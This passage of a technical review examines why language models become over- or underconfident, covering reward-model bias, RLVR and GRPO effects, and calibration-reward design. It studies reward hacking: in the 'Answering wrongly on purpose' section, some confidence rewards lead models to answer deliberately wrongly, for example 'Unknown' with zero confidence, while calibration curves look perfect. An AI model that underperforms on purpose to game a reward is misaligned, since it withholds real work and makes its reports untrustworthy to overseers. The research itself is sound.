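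*Restoring Calibration* also finds that fine-tuning with knowledge from the relevant field reduces overconfidence, which agrees with the gains from supervised training on matching examples in the previous section. However, a model can be "calibratable" even if a single temperature can't repair it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can adjust its confidence by different amounts on different questions, so it may succeed on a model whose raters responded to style.

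### Reward models that prefer high confidence

The exponent explains why answer probabilities become extreme. Preference optimisation can inflate a model's written statements of confidence in a different way, because the reward model scores them as part of the response.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer high confidence for its own sake. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then attached a random confidence score to each response. High scores were between 7 and 10 and low scores between 0 and 3. They compared the responses in four ways:

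| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Better against worse response, with no scores | Whether the reward model can recognise quality |
| Better response with a low score against worse response with a high score | Whether confidence can outweigh quality |
| Better response with a high score against the same response with a low score | Whether confidence matters when quality is equal and good |
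| Worse response with a high score against the same response with a low score | Whether confidence matters when quality is equal and poor |

They tested a conventional reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model whose probabilities also imply a reward. Without scores, both models usually recognised the better response. When the two responses were identical, both models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even if the response was poor. The confidence score also outweighed quality in many of the mixed pairs. The identical pairs are the most convincing part of the experiment because they differ only in the score.

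Even a small preference of this kind can have a large effect, because the exponent applies to it too. Suppose the reward model scores a response 0.5 higher when it ends in "9" than when it ends in "2", which corresponds to 62 per cent of raters preferring the confident version. With a β of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of writing "9" instead of "2" by about 150. Fitting a temperature to the answer letters would not correct this, because it does not change the probabilities of the confidence numbers.

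Leng and colleagues then trained models with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. One run used ordinary prompts, and another used the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the model answered without written reasoning. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every level.

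| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% |

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, each with and without written reasoning), although the paper describes it as harming calibration. The implied confidence of direct answers rose slightly on all six datasets, but accuracy usually rose by more. For Mistral-7B, the ECE of direct answers increased on five of the six datasets, by at most 1.7 points.

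The second PPO run, whose prompts asked for confidence scores, is better evidence for the proposed mechanism, because ordinary prompts give the reward model few such scores to reward. ECE was higher after this run than after ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve Llama comparisons. On GSM8K and an object-counting test, accuracy and ECE for direct answers added up to exactly 100 per cent, and confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had apparently learned to claim complete confidence every time.

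But the instruction-tuned model was already very overconfident. On GSM8K without written reasoning, it was right 12 per cent of the time and its implied average confidence was 98 per cent. So an analyst who finds a chat model writing "95 per cent" after most of its answers can't conclude that training with a reward model caused this.

### Locating the inflation inside the network

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise written confidence. They studied two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the gap between the model's internal scores for high numbers, such as 85 and 90, and its scores for low ones, such as 10 and 20.

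The researchers took prompts containing the model's wrong answers and made a copy of each, changing only the answer to the correct one. They focused on cases where the model was confident in its wrong answer and became much less confident when the prompt contained the correct one. They then compared the network's activity in the two versions to estimate how much each internal connection contributed to the misplaced confidence.

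A small share of each network's connections accounted for most of the effect. Each model has more than 500,000 connections, and keeping only the 3,000 most important preserved at least 70 per cent of the signal. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of it on the two datasets used for this check. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for three different sets of questions. Their effect on confidence depended little on whether the answer was correct.

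The researchers then altered ten components while the model was generating its confidence score. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best adjustment reduced ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama. They tested these adjustments on whole datasets, so the gains weren't limited to the cases used to find the components. On MMLU, the best reductions were much smaller, about a third in Qwen and 57 per cent in Llama.

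The method with the lowest ECE produced worse forecasts overall than a gentler one. In Llama, overwriting the components' activity with an average value gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Subtracting part of the overconfident signal instead left a higher ECE of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score of 0.146. Overwriting had probably removed some of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones, making the model a little more like the constant spam filter in the first section.

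A fixed tendency to write high numbers, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct, would be expected from training with the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested. But Zhao and colleagues didn't examine the same models before preference optimisation or before instruction tuning, so the tendency could have come from either stage, or from pretraining text in which people seldom describe themselves as 20 per cent sure. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints as the next step.

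### Softening the preference objective

If the exponent makes probabilities too extreme, developers can change the objective that produces it. The KL penalty does two things at once. It discourages answers that the reference model considers unlikely, and it rewards the new model for keeping its probabilities spread out. Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each part its own weight. The weight on staying near the reference model is still β, and the weight on spread is α. For two answers the optimum becomes

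new log-odds = (β/α) × reference log-odds + (1/α) × log-odds of p

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. If β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns both answers the same probability, an answer that 80 per cent of raters prefer gets a probability of 99.9999 per cent when α is 0.1, 99.9 per cent when α is 0.2, and 80 per cent when α is 1. When α is 1, the objective is a proper scoring rule for the raters' preferences, apart from the reference model's remaining influence.

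Slocum and colleagues tested calibration by training versions of an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with different ratios of α to β. They measured the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The DPO version was clearly worse calibrated than the starting model. Raising the ratio reduced the calibration error, and the trained models soon became better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy similar to DPO's. A ratio slightly above 1 improved both accuracy and calibration compared with DPO.

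This is good evidence that the sharpness of the objective contributes to the miscalibration. But soft preference learning may not be worth the retraining if the goal is only to fix multiple-choice answers. The formula shows that it divides the DPO model's log-odds by α/β, which for a one-token answer is the same as applying an ordinary temperature to the DPO model. Slocum and colleagues agree that an ordinary temperature works well in that case.

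The two methods differ for longer responses. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, so an unsuitable token becomes slightly more likely each time. If the chance of picking one is 1 per cent per token, a 100-token response has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. When Slocum and colleagues sampled short stories from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, one of them broke down into fragments of code. Soft preference learning flattens the probabilities of whole responses and preserves their order, so nonsense stays less likely than good text.

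It also made repeated answers more varied. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts per problem, it beat DPO by 10 per cent and DPO with a raised temperature by 4 per cent. DPO remained better on easy and medium problems. Greater variety should reduce sampled confidence, since fewer repeated answers will agree, but Slocum and colleagues tested calibration only on answer letters. They also found that quality declined at high ratios, and that the best results came from settings that were far from matching the raters' split exactly.

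Xiao and colleagues go further and remove the reference model from the objective, leaving only the reward and the bonus for spread. In theory the model then reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly, but their OPT-1.3B model produced gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The reward model had never learned to score meaningless text, which vastly outnumbers meaningful text.

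They solved this by applying the new rule only to responses with a reasonably high probability under the reference model. The resulting models matched the reward model's preferences more closely than ordinary RLHF models did. A measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This is calibration to preferences, and the experiments don't show whether the models' confidence became a better guide to the truth.

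### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Softening the objective would reduce the effect of a reward model's preference for high numbers but not remove the preference. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing it, neither of which requires the correct answers.

The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on responses with random confidence scores. The reward model learns to reward high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The language model then trains with PPO on the prompts, some of which ask for confidence. On CommonsenseQA, direct answers had an ECE of 0.121, compared with 0.222 after training on the same prompts with the original reward model. ECE was also lower on all the other datasets. Only the reward model differed between these runs, so the comparison also supports the claim that the original reward model's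 preference for high confidence was inflating the confidence scores.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the confidence score from the response, scores the answer by itself, and compares the result with a running average of recent rewards:

corrected reward = answer's reward + 2 × (answer's reward − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

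If an answer scores 1 point above average, stating 100 per cent adds 1 point to the reward and stating 0 per cent subtracts 1. For an answer 1 point below average, the effects reverse. PPO-C reduced the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.046, with an implied average confidence of 82 per cent and an accuracy of 77 per cent. Both methods kept scores on general chat tests close to ordinary PPO's.

Both methods lowered the models' confidence on this test but did not improve resolution much. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was 59 per cent in the instruction-tuned model, 56 per cent after PPO-M and 58 per cent after PPO-C. On GSM8K without written reasoning, the PPO-C model was right 10 per cent of the time, but its implied average confidence was still 91 per cent.

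Leng and colleagues adapted the first method to DPO by adding the same comparisons of high and low confidence to its loss. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced the ECE of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 0.177 to 0.051. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same data, without the confidence comparisons, reduced it to 0.116, so nearly half of the gain came from the extra data. On SciQ, a set of science questions, ordinary DPO did much better than the adapted method, with an ECE of 0.015 compared with 0.097.

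Another weakness of PPO-C is that its correction isn't a proper scoring rule. As with the reward for correct answers in the first section, the best policy is always extreme. The model should state 100 per cent when it expects to score above average and 0 per cent when it expects to score below.

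## Reinforcement learning on correct answers and on stated confidence

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, so human raters' preference for confident-sounding responses can't affect the reward. RLVR still makes probabilities more extreme, because a model gets the most reward by always giving its best guess.

### Why sampled confidence rises toward 100 per cent

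Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, and the right answer is A for 60 per cent of them and B for the rest. As in the first section's example, the model scores most by always answering A. This averages 0.60 points per question, compared with 0.52 for answering A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Always answering A makes its sampled confidence 100 per cent, but its accuracy is 60 per cent, so maximising the reward has moved a calibrated model 40 points below the diagonal.

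The pressure weakens as the model approaches certainty. If the model answers A with probability q, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.2q, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of q is 0.2·q(1−q). The gradient is 0.048 when q is 60 per cent and 0.0095, about a fifth as large, when q is 95 per cent. A KL penalty, if the developers use one, also keeps the optimal q below 100 per cent, as it does in preference optimisation.

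*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states a stronger result, that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. This claim is too strong. The reward favours a single answer, but most questions have many correct written solutions that reach it, and a model that divides its probability among them earns the same reward as one that always writes the same solution.

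In practice, training often reduces the variety of solutions too. *SCARL* (2026) describes this loss as well documented and cites a result that explains when it happens. A model's entropy falls when its already likely responses also receive above-average rewards. This is normal for a competent model, because its likely responses are right more often than its unlikely ones.

The model may also become more certain without making better use of the evidence. *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR* (2026) studies models that answer questions about videos. It compares the direction of each training update with the directions that would reduce the entropy of the model's predictions when it has the video and when it has only the text. The updates could also sharpen the text-only predictions, so the paper concludes that the models were becoming more confident in what the text suggested,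 without necessarily using the video any better.

The same pressure can improve calibration at first. When base models write out their reasoning, the curve for their sampled confidence starts above the diagonal, meaning they are underconfident, so sharpening their answers should bring it closer to the diagonal. A reasoning model may therefore be well calibrated because its training happened to stop at the right point.

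### Confidence during a training run

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. They tested the model on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence hardly differed from one response to another.

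They also calculated ECE using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, since better accuracy alone can lower ordinary ECE. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Overconfidence grew about half as much as confidence, presumably because accuracy also improved.

It is unclear which kind of confidence these averages describe. The paper's formula for token confidence is the product of all the token probabilities. For a 500-token solution, that product would be below 1 per cent even if each token had a probability of 99 per cent. The figure of 0.88 must therefore come from another measure, such as an average over tokens or a number the model wrote.

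Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy conflicts with reducing overconfidence. If an overconfident model's most confident responses are also the ones most often right, strengthening them raises accuracy but also raises confidence that is already too high. Their method, DCPO, therefore has the model write a confidence number after its solution and rewards the two separately. The solution is rewarded only for being correct, and the number only for being close to a target. The target combines the correctness of that response with the success rate of the group of responses to the same question. On five mathematics tests, DCPO reduced average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

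But DCPO's reward for stated confidence isn't a proper scoring rule, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target. Suppose the model is right 70 per cent of the time on a question, can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, and the two parts of the target count equally. The target is then 85 per cent for a right response and 35 per cent for a wrong one. The model minimises the expected distance by always stating the more common target, 85 per cent. If it is right 30 per cent of the time, it does best by stating 15 per cent. The method can therefore make stated confidence too extreme, although less so than it was before.

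### Written confidence under a correctness reward

Ordinary RLVR doesn't score the confidence a model writes. Suppose the model writes "95" four times as often as "60" after a certain answer. If the answer is right, training raises the probability of whichever number the model wrote. This happens to "95" four times as often, but each increase is a quarter as large because a policy gradient changes a choice less when it is already likely. The two effects cancel on average, and they also cancel after a wrong answer.

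Stated confidence therefore mostly stays the same during training, and it usually starts high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any further reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5 per cent of the responses had a stated confidence below 50 per cent, and the numbers clustered at the same few high values whether the answers were right or wrong. Training can still change these numbers indirectly, since they depend on the same weights as the answers.

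Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, tried to improve calibration without rewarding confidence. They asked the model to predict whether its response would succeed, then gave extra weight in training to responses where the prediction was wrong. On science questions, 75 per cent of the responses that the model predicted would succeed were failures at the start of ordinary training, and 34 per cent were failures by the end. Doubling the weight of responses with wrong predictions lowered the final figure to 24 per cent. Adding weight to randomly chosen responses left it at 33 per cent, so the choice of responses mattered. In tasks with several turns, the more common error was predicting failure when the response succeeded. The direction of miscalibration can therefore depend on the task as well as the reward.

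### How GRPO can distort an honest reward

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If each question has a fixed answer and the reward is 1 or 0, the division affects how much each question counts but not which answers score higher. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that the division causes severe overconfidence when outcomes are random, as in many scientific experiments.

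One study trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and based the reward on log loss, so a model should have done best by stating the probability it believed. In a simulation with 20 categories of event, each with a different true frequency, a simple model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Training with GRPO pushed its stated probability to 1 per cent for every category with a true frequency below one half, and to 99 per cent for every category with a true frequency above one half.

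| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the gene experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. Accuracy was almost the same for all three algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault.

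For example, suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time, and a group contains one forecast of 70 per cent and one of 90 per cent. The higher forecast's log score is better by 0.25 when the event happens and worse by 1.10 when it doesn't. On average, it is worse by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap 2 in both cases. The higher forecast is then better on average by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8, because it scores better more often and the size of the gap when it scores worse no longer matters.

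In the simulation, events that the model gave a 99 per cent chance would happen about 75 per cent of the time, because their true frequencies were spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent. That gives a slope of about 0.24. One line of the algorithm made the curve this flat, though an analyst might blame a reward for correct answers or overfitting.

### Rewarding honest confidence

To train written confidence directly, developers can make the reward depend on it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. In ordinary RLVR, f is always 1 and g is always 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness:

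f(c) = 1 − (1−c)²

g(c) = −c²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for stating confidence c is p·[1 − (1−c)²] − (1−p)·c². Its derivative with respect to c is 2p(1−c) − 2(1−p)c, which simplifies to 2(p − c). The expected reward therefore increases until c reaches p and decreases after that, so it is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right.

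An honest model's expected reward is p², so it also earns more by being right more often. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR substantially improved calibration while maintaining accuracy, both on data like the training set and on other data. But Ma and colleagues found that RLCR's accuracy was 4.3 per cent below DCPO's on their mathematics tests. The reward gives the model no incentive to be less accurate, so such a loss of accuracy would have to come from how training reaches the optimum.

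### Answering wrongly on purpose

Some rewards that make honest confidence optimal also give the model an incentive to answer badly. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which pairs of f and g avoid this. If the model states its true probability of being right, p, its expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Becoming more accurate therefore never lowers its expected reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f should rise with confidence and g should fall, checking this near zero confidence is enough.

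RLCR passes, because f and g are both 0 there. Brier-2, which doubles RLCR's Brier penalty, fails. A right answer given with zero confidence earns −1, and a wrong one earns 0. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, its expected reward for trying to answer correctly and stating 30 per cent confidence is −0.12, but it can get 0 by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. The deliberate wrong answer gives a higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50 per cent. With Log-1, which adds a log-loss penalty to the reward for correctness, that threshold is about 65 per cent.

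*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to log loss having no upper limit, and says the Brier score avoids it by being bounded. The analysis by Tan and colleagues contradicts this. Brier-2 can be exploited even though it is bounded, and their "Brier-log hybrid", which can't be exploited, has an unlimited penalty for confident errors.

They tested the schemes on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions with accompanying documents, some of which they had removed. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B after training:

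| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Brier-2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Log-1 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier score or log loss alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, Log-1 reduced accuracy more than Brier-2 did, and the relative loss was greatest on hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both schemes reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. But on BigMath, another mathematics set, accuracy with Brier-2 stayed within half a point of its usual level, even on hard questions that the model got right only a third of the time. The theory explains the incentive but doesn't predict whether a model will learn to act on it during training.

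A model that always answers "Unknown" with zero confidence, and is always wrong, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, so a calibration curve wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Moving the curve by changing the reward

Tan and colleagues also built a range of rewards under which a model always does best by stating its confidence honestly and never gains from deliberate errors. The rewards differ in how much the model loses by overstating or understating its confidence. The table gives the expected loss, calculated from their formulas, when the true chance of being right is 70 per cent.

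| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Rewards near the top were predicted to leave models more overconfident than rewards near the bottom. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on all four of their datasets (the original HotpotQA, HotpotQA-Modified, BigMath and DeepMath), Qwen3-4B on two of them and Gemma 4 E2B on one. No run used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that division can't explain the results. For most tests, they sampled 16 responses per question and subtracted average confidence from accuracy.

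On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after training on correctness alone and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000. It was well calibrated with RLCR and with the Brier-log hybrid. The other combinations of model and dataset showed the same trend, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues attribute this exception to a high rate of wrongly formatted responses, which lowered accuracy and distorted the comparison with confidence.

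This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models, because within each combination only the reward changed. But the rewards differ in strength as well as in balance. Overconfidence-1000 penalises a confidence of 90 per cent a tenth as much as RLCR does, so it may leave the model's high initial confidence in place. Starting from an underconfident model would distinguish the two explanations, because a weak reward would leave that model underconfident, while a reward that favours overconfidence should push it past the diagonal.

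Accuracy was mostly similar across the range. The main exception was on DeepMath, where Qwen2.5-3B got 33 per cent of the easy questions right after training with the Brier-log hybrid, compared with 53 per cent after training on correctness alone. A harsh penalty for overconfidence may make learning harder even when it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

### Starting values that resist training

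Even a reward with the right optimum can only act on numbers that the model writes during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that the gradient for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model writes it:

gradient for value i = probability of value i × (its expected reward − average expected reward)

Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time on some questions but writes "95" as its confidence in 99 per cent of its responses and "30" in the other 1 per cent. With the Brier score, the gradient toward "30" is 0.004, compared with 0.106 if the model wrote both equally often. Only 8 per cent of groups of eight responses would contain a "30".

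After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had shifted its responses among a few common confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, while its average confidence was only 10 points lower. If its average confidence matched its accuracy on Math500, that confidence would be about 29 points too high on MinervaMath. The same model can therefore look calibrated or overconfident depending on the test.

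CalibSFT aims to improve calibration with a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). It selects equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61 per cent of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones. DCPO uses a similar mixed target, but under a proper scoring rule a model scores best by stating the target's average, which is the true success rate. Across 16 tests and five methods of confidence training, CalibSFT improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, with similar accuracy.

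Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that written confidence stayed concentrated on a few values after GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. They replaced the written number with the relative probability of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. This value can vary continuously, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to sample a better number. The resulting confidence values covered the whole range, and the method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared on mathematics and code.

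Confidence training may also teach a model to predict how consistent its answers will be on unfamiliar subjects, rather than how likely they are to be right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The predictions tracked the models' true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model's answers concentrated on one option. Rewarding correctness makes answers more consistent even when they are wrong, so it could inflate this kind of confidence on unfamiliar questions.

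### Calibration of frontier models in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, is one of the few prominent benchmarks with published calibration figures. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page measures the gap between accuracy and the confidence each model writes. It squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root of the result, which makes the error at least as large as ordinary ECE. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article lists these figures from May 2026:

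| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |

The last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give the highest average confidence each model could have had. GPT-5.4 Pro was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro but much better calibrated. By late November 2026, the top model on the Scale Labs page had an accuracy of 55 per cent and a calibration error of 39. The runner-up had an accuracy of 47 per cent and an error of 20, the lowest listed. Sonnet 5.5, a newer entry, had an accuracy but no calibration figure.

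Training alone doesn't explain errors this large, because the organisers kept only questions that several leading models had got wrong. This favours questions on which models are confidently wrong, so even a model that is well calibrated elsewhere could fall below the diagonal here. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Wikipedia cites a 2025 FutureHouse investigation suggesting that around 30 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could have wrong reference answers.

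Calibration errors also do not always increase with each generation of reasoning models. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported that the two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on the same exam.

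## Hedging: probabilities too close to the middle

Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning mostly push stated probabilities toward the extremes. But researchers who use language models to forecast real events, such as whether a bill will pass or a share price will rise by a certain date, often find that the models' answers stay too close to 50 per cent. This hedging makes the calibration curve for "yes" steeper than the diagonal.

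### The caution explanation

The usual explanation is that preference optimisation teaches models to be cautious. Raters may prefer answers that allow for unexpected outcomes, and a model trained on their choices could apply the same caution to its probabilities.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, suggested that safety training made their system hedge. The system searched for news and averaged several forecasts from language models. Its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 of the crowds on forecasting websites. The two scores were almost equal on the half of the forecasts where the crowd's probability was between 30 and 70 per cent, so nearly all of the gap came from the other half, where the scores work out at about 0.12 for the system and 0.05 for the crowd. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the system would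 also score this way if it had missed some of the news that made the crowd confident.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) say in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge toward 50 per cent, that this probably comes from RLHF, and that changing the prompt did little to stop it. As an illustration, they describe a model that gives a probability of 60 per cent to an event whose true probability is 85 per cent. They give two examples of hedging in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, but don't compare a model before and after RLHF.

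In one example, o3 forecast whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. It estimated that the index rises in about 61 per cent of months, and lowered its forecast from 62 to 60 per cent. The index did rise, but one outcome doesn't show that 60 per cent was too low. The other example asked whether a swimming world record would survive the next month. Here o3 lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 per cent and wrote that it was doing so to hedge against unknowns. The change raised its Brier score on that question by only 0.0005.

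### Cautious words and cautious numbers

Cautious wording is poor evidence that a model's probabilities are hedged. A model can list many things that might go wrong and still state 95 per cent, or write "very likely" and state 60 per cent. Hedging can be detected only by comparing the stated probabilities with outcomes.

The reasoning may not even determine the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, asked a forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, the same questions with and without written reasoning. Its average confidence on each question hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. If o3 works similarly, its remarks about lowering a forecast may have little effect on the final number.

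Forecasts that cluster around 50 per cent aren't necessarily hedged, since the model may know nothing about a set of events that happen half the time.

### Multiplying the log-odds

Stronger evidence comes from what happened when Alur and colleagues made their system's forecasts more extreme. The system runs ten agents on each question, and each agent searches the news and makes its own forecast. The researchers averaged the ten forecasts and multiplied the log-odds of the average by √3 (about 1.73), a form of Platt scaling. This turns 60 per cent into 67 and 70 per cent into 81, and leaves 50 per cent unchanged.

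The correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60 and 80 per cent, followed by those between 20 and 40. Forecasts on the wrong side of 50 per cent got worse, because the correction pushes them further from the truth.

The researchers took the value √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden, who proposed it in 2022 for combining the forecasts of several experts. The best multiplier for the AIA system was 2.27, but it improved only slightly on √3. A correction fitted to the ForecastBench questions scored 0.1071, and one fitted to questions collected by Halawi and colleagues scored 0.1104. The right amount of correction therefore seems to depend on the questions.

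These results are good evidence that the averaged forecasts were hedged. They also suggest that the hedging was milder than in the illustration, because turning 60 per cent into 85 would take a multiplier of 4.3.

### Why averages look cautious

Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to forecasts by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It improved those forecasts too, with a best multiplier of 1.72. People haven't been through RLHF, so a multiplier above 1 isn't evidence of RLHF. The AIA system's higher value could be partly due to something specific to language models, but the system's score changed so little between 1.73 and 2.27 that the two values are hard to tell apart.

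Prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can produce a calibration curve of the same shape. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that prices for political events were too close to 50 per cent on both. The effect was stronger for large trades on Kalshi, but this difference did not replicate on Polymarket.

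The AIA forecasts, the superforecasters' forecasts and the market prices all combine several opinions. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this alone can make a forecast look hedged.

One reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose an event initially seems as likely as not, and two forecasters with independent evidence each conclude that its probability is 70 per cent. Each piece of evidence favours the event by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84 per cent. The average of the two forecasts is still 70 per cent, even though neither forecaster was too cautious. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of different forecasts is always suboptimal, even if each forecast makes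 sense given what the forecaster knows.

The size of the correction depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, as *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows. If both forecasters had read only the same article, the right combined forecast would be 70 per cent. Suppose instead that both saw a poll that justified 60 per cent, and each also had a separate report that raised the forecast to 70. Combining both reports with the poll, counted once, gives 78 per cent, a multiplier of about 1.5.

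The other reason is random error. Probabilities can't go above 100 per cent, so error can lower a high forecast more than it can raise it. Suppose two forecasters should both say 90 per cent, but one is too high by 1.5 in log-odds and the other is too low by the same amount. They say 98 and 67 per cent, which average 82. According to Baron and colleagues, the median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does an average of the log-odds.

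Random error probably explains little of the AIA result. The median of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1138, almost the same as the average's. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities before multiplying by √3 gave a slightly worse score, 0.1085 compared with 0.1076. The superforecasters' figure was also a median, of about eight forecasts per question, and a multiplier still improved it.

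Independent evidence is a more plausible cause, because the ten agents searched separately and their searches could differ a lot. But they all used the same model and may often have found the same articles.

### Plotting forecasts before averaging

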